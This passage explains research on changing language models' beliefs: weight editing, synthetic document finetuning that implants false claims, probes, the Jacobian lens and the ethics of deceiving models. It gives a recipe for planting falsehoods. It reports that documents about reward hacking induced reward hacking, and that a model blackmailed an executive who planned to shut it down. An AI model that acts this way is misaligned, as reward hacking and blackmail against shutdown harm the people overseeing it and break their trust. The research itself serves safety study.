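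Training can also teach a model to revise its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) inserted particular beliefs into the activations of models trained to update in a Bayesian way. The models' recommendations changed to fit the inserted beliefs, while inserting a random vector had almost no effect. These results weaken the claim that models have no learned way to revise their beliefs, but they involve changes to the context and activations, not the weights.

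Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, tried to teach a model to revise its beliefs through changes to its weights. Their method trains a second network to modify the gradient step that a new fact produces. That network's loss depends on how well the edited model then answers questions about the fact's consequences. If the new fact is that Keir Starmer has become prime minister, for example, one question might be when the prime minister was born. They trained the second network on 3,686 examples and tested the method on new facts with a Llama model of 1 billion weights.

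| Method | Correct when the new fact states the answer | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT (the better of two versions) | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| New fact placed in the context | 36.7% | 22.4% |

On the questions that required an inference, PropMEND did as well as putting the fact in the context. Both scores are low partly because many of the questions involve obscure people, so the model may not have known the other facts it needed. In a second test, about well-known people and places, PropMEND answered 64.0% of the questions correctly when they resembled those it had trained on, but 17.7% in the hardest setting, which involved unfamiliar kinds of question. The second network seems to have learned mainly to work out particular kinds of consequence, rather than to revise beliefs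 in general.

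## Changing beliefs with new training documents

A developer can use a method called synthetic document finetuning to make a model treat Melbourne as Australia's capital, by training it on thousands of news reports, timetables and school essays that treat this as fact. The documents can also include background that a one-sentence edit leaves out, such as parliament's move from Canberra last year. This method implants plausible claims much more deeply than weight editing does, but it has side effects, and researchers disagree about whether anyone should deliberately teach a model falsehoods.

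### From a described world to a trained model

Rowan Wang and colleagues published the method on Anthropic's research blog in April 2025. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) then refined it and tested it in detail. One false claim it uses is that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than 350 °F.

The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

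A language model then writes documents set in that world. It lists types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises each one. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, at a cost of roughly $80. Making the documents varied takes some care. One team that used a similar process found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its documents.

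Next, the researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages and put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. A model trained only on documents about cakes can lower its loss by predicting cakes in every context, and it may then mention them in unrelated conversations. The web pages discourage this habit because predicting cakes there raises the loss. The tag gives the model a better cue for when to predict cakes, and because the researchers exclude the tag from the loss, the model doesn't learn to write it.

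Finally, they fine-tune a finished chatbot on the mixture, using LoRA and the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The 20 million synthetic tokens are very few compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but they all support one claim, and the model is trained on them last.

### How far implanted claims reach

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth by testing how widely a model applies an implanted claim, whether it keeps the claim under pressure, and whether its activations represent the claim as true. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and graded the claims by plausibility.

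| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of recent events |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
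| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

The researchers also tried prompting and AlphaEdit for comparison. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of standing instructions for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective set. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the world into single sentences and edited each one into the model's weights.

To test how far the false claim's influence extended, the researchers gave the models practical tasks in which the claim mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about the claim's direct consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and requested Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. A bakery's maintenance budget, for example, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer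 fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

The prompted models and the models trained on documents both applied most of the claims in these tasks, but did so less reliably with egregious ones. The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one part of the story without the rest, and giving it more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit can link Australia to Melbourne but has no natural way to express a story with many parts.

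The scores for events after the cutoff should be read with caution, because even without training on the new documents, the model gave many answers that fitted the false claims. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so a history without them seemed plausible.

### Beliefs under pressure

The prompted models did about as well as the models trained on documents until the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. They also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The prompted models often gave up their claims, while the models trained on documents kept most of theirs,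 apart from the egregious ones, and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented world.

It was reasonable for the prompted models to give up the claim, because their only reason to accept it was an assertion in their context that conflicted with everything else they had learned. Claude was also right in these debates, so a model that kept its belief was resisting good arguments.

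Some beliefs depended on the task. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This fits the picture of a model as a simulator, since a physics student and a fact-checker would write different things.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would expose the falsehoods. They implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and pushed it to reason longer and look for contradictions. This had almost no effect. In one case the model noted that 350 °F is common advice, then settled on the implanted figure of 450 °F. Models switched between the true and false claims during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself. A model better trained to question its own beliefs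 might do better.

In several families of open models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

### What probes find

The researchers first applied an ordinary truth probe, fitted to general knowledge, to the models' activations. A claim passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. Most claims passed, apart from the egregious ones, whether the researchers had used training documents or prompts. Since the prompted models dropped their claims so easily, an ordinary probe classifying a claim as true is weak evidence that the model firmly believes it.

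A stricter test is whether any linear classifier, or probe, can separate implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. They fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Without the implanted truths, the probe could have succeeded just by recognising claims from synthetic documents.

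This probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five claims about events before it. The model therefore represented the missed claims much like genuine knowledge.

The model may believe a claim even if the probe flags it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. The probe could therefore separate implanted claims from ordinary facts even if the model believed both.

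### Which documents change a belief

Models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, with egregious claims needing the most. The best predictor of success was the probability that the model, before this training, assigned to the false answer when offered both the true and false answers. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

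When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model answered direct questions about as well but applied the claim less widely. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they compared rewrites of a document in several genres with repeated copies of it.

Models believed the claims about equally whether Slocum and colleagues attributed them to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests. Li and colleagues had found that models prefer information in newspaper style to information in the style of a novel, but they tested sources that contradicted each other, while Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents all agreed.

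The most surprising result is that warning models about false documents did not always stop them from believing the claims. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. These warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

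The loss helps explain this. A warning does not change which words come next, so the model still has to learn to predict "450 °F" in a baking manual. The gradient step does not require the model to store the claim as false.

One kind of label did work, which was an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. The researchers trained models on conversations, rather than documents, that began with this instruction. When they removed it, the models no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the models play a role without changing their ordinary beliefs. Another possible explanation is that a model has less need to store a claim it can copy from the instruction. That can't fully explain the result, because the longer warnings also summarised the claims and the models still came to believe most of them.

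### Training on stories and questions

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) uses a short story about each new fact, rather than forty thousand documents, and then trains the model to reason with the fact. If the new fact is that McDonald's has a new chief executive called Robert Sterling, the story explains how he got the job. The model then writes questions that require both the new fact and something it already knows, such as "What is the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads?"

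Two copies of the model answer each question. The teacher has the story in its context, while the student usually does not. Training adjusts the student to reduce

D = Σ p(teacher) × ln[p(teacher) / p(student)]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives each 0.5, D is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher, so the student has to store in its weights what the teacher reads in the story.

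The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3 32B when it reasoned before answering. Realistic updates include the new chief executive, and implausible ones include Swedish becoming the official language of Japan. In the "Direct questions" version of the method, the questions ask only for the new fact.

| Training | Realistic: new fact itself | Realistic: combining two or three new facts | Implausible: multi-step questions |
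|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.5% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Direct questions, answers only | 98.2% | 84.4% | 41.8% |
| Direct questions, with reasoning | 100% | 45.8% | 60.8% |
| Multi-step questions, answers only | 98.2% | 99.0% | 43.6% |
| Multi-step questions, with reasoning | 100% | 58.3% | 83.0% |

Practice using a fact clearly helped the model use it elsewhere. For implausible facts, the model also needed examples of the teacher's reasoning. Without them, it might recall a new fact while working through a question, label it "fictional" and return to the old one. Slocum and colleagues saw little of this in the same model, perhaps because they trained it on far more text per claim.

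Gao and colleagues also found that the stories mattered. When they gave the teacher a bare sentence instead of stories, it sometimes wrote that it had to go along with the user's fact even though it conflicted with reality. The student then learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption. Facts from earlier batches faded only modestly as the researchers added later ones, but the model sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong.

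### One model for any claim

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever appears inside a particular tag in its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each document's claim in the tag and computing the loss only on the documents. They also included some true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions with the tag empty or missing.

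They then put new claims in the tag. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the claim and never mention the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond the first 100 claims added about 0.1.

The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made the test easier. On false claims from two public collections, the rate rose from about 16% with 100 training claims to about 60% with 4,000. Results were less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B. It acted on about 90% of the claims, but it acted without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the tag.

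On Fermi estimates and questions about consequences, the 8-billion-weight model came close to models trained on a single claim, except for events after the cutoff. It was more likely than those models to abandon a claim when a user pushed back. In one test, it kept the claim in 47% of conversations after a user told it twice that it was wrong, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt, rewarding it for acting on the claim without mentioning the source. This raised the belief rate further and increased the share of claims kept under push-back to 55%, but it made the belief rate weaker evidence of belief. A model that never mentioned the prompt before this training probably wasn't treating the claim as something from the prompt, but afterwards it might just have learned not to mention the prompt. In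 one early run, the model reached a belief rate of 100% by writing almost no reasoning at all.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers therefore used a measure they had not trained against, the Jacobian lens. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 to find words that a model's activations point towards, even if the model never writes them.

A Jacobian is a grid of slopes. Here, each slope gives how much one number in the model's final activations changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers estimate such a grid, J, for each layer from a small set of texts. They multiply the layer's activations h by J and convert the result into token scores, as the model does at its last layer:

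token scores ≈ U × norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and U is the grid that turns final activations into scores. Suppose h is (2, 1) and, leaving out the rescaling, U and J together score "false" as 0.1 times the first number plus 3 times the second, and "correct" as the first number plus 0.2 times the second. "False" scores 3.2 and "correct" 2.2, so the layer points more towards "false".

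Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count for the middle layers just after the model read a claim in the tag.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one claim | That claim | 0.006 |
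| Trained on one claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The model trained to believe the tag showed barely more doubt about false claims than about true ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so a failure of the original lens does not explain it.

But the counts may be low because the model stopped checking what it reads in the prompt, which is different from believing it. When the researchers put other false statements in the prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones, so training had reduced signs of doubt about statements in the prompt generally. Before reinforcement learning, the lens also failed to predict which claims the model would keep under push-back, although it predicted this moderately well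 afterwards.

### Side effects

Training a model to believe one false claim can make it harder for a probe to distinguish unrelated true and false statements. One researcher fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on documents supporting each of three egregious claims, then applied a truth probe to simple, unrelated statements. Before training, the probe gave true statements an average probability of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Afterwards the gap was 0.67 to 0.78, and fitting a new probe did not restore it. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics narrowed it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause.

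Models also become worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. They computed each model's credence that a thing was real from the probabilities it gave to the answers "real" and "fictional", much as Hofweber and colleagues do with "yes" and "no". They then calculated the separation, which is the average credence for real things minus the average for invented ones.

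| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models trained on one claim still recognised real things, but they became much more likely to accept names they had not been taught. Well-known fiction such as Hogwarts was less affected, with separation falling only from 0.992 to 0.925. The model trained to believe the tag did better, possibly because its training also included true claims and ordinary questions.

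Training on one subject leaves other traces, which researchers can read in the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated web text through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in their activations at the first five tokens. Adding the average difference back to a model that had learned about cakes made it write about baking when asked for a joke. In tests on 33 models, 20 of which had learned false claims from synthetic documents, an AI agent with access to the differences identified the general subject of the training 91% of the time, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models.

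Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting, in which the model learns to predict its training subject in any context. Mixing in as much ordinary text as synthetic text removed most of the traces, but in one small Llama model it also weakened the implanted belief.

Training documents can change a model's behaviour as well as its beliefs. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents discussing Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored could make the model do so more or less often, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of the behaviour.

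### Whether to teach models falsehoods

Safety researchers want to implant false beliefs partly because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Its behaviour would be more informative if it believed the situation was real. Researchers also build known flaws into models to check whether auditors can find them. Some have tried replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible errors.

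The benefits aren't guaranteed. Sutradhar and Roger gave their larger model a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 trials with no claim in the tag, and in 8 of 120 with a claim that the situation was real. It rarely suspected a test even without the claim, so the method had little chance to help.

Critics object that developers who deliberately deceive their models set up an adversarial relationship with them. Pretraining text inevitably contains lies and mistakes, but developers choose fine-tuning data, much as they choose instructions. A model that learns that developers put falsehoods in that data has less reason to trust anything else they tell it, including notices like the one Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 about events after its training cutoff.

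Some critics also expect the beliefs to be shallow, like slogans that people repeat under a dictatorship. The evidence supports this for claims that contradict basic knowledge, but much less for plausible ones. Models continued to defend the plausible claims in debate, and even the strictest probes sometimes failed to pick them out.

Defenders of the method would mostly confine it to research models, which run in small numbers and never serve the public. If a developer uses it more widely, they recommend telling the model that some of its training documents are false, as a lecturer might warn a class that parts of a course on dangerous viruses are deliberately wrong. Critics reply that this warning could make the model doubt the accurate documents too.

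Warning a model that it may be trained to hold false beliefs would be more honest than saying nothing, but it probably wouldn't let the model work out which of its beliefs are false. When Slocum and colleagues taught models about synthetic document finetuning before using it on them, the implanted beliefs were just as strong. Using the method only on research models may not contain the damage to trust either, because a model in public use can't easily rule out that it is a research copy being tested. One defender of the method concedes that lying to research models could make deployed models less trusting too.
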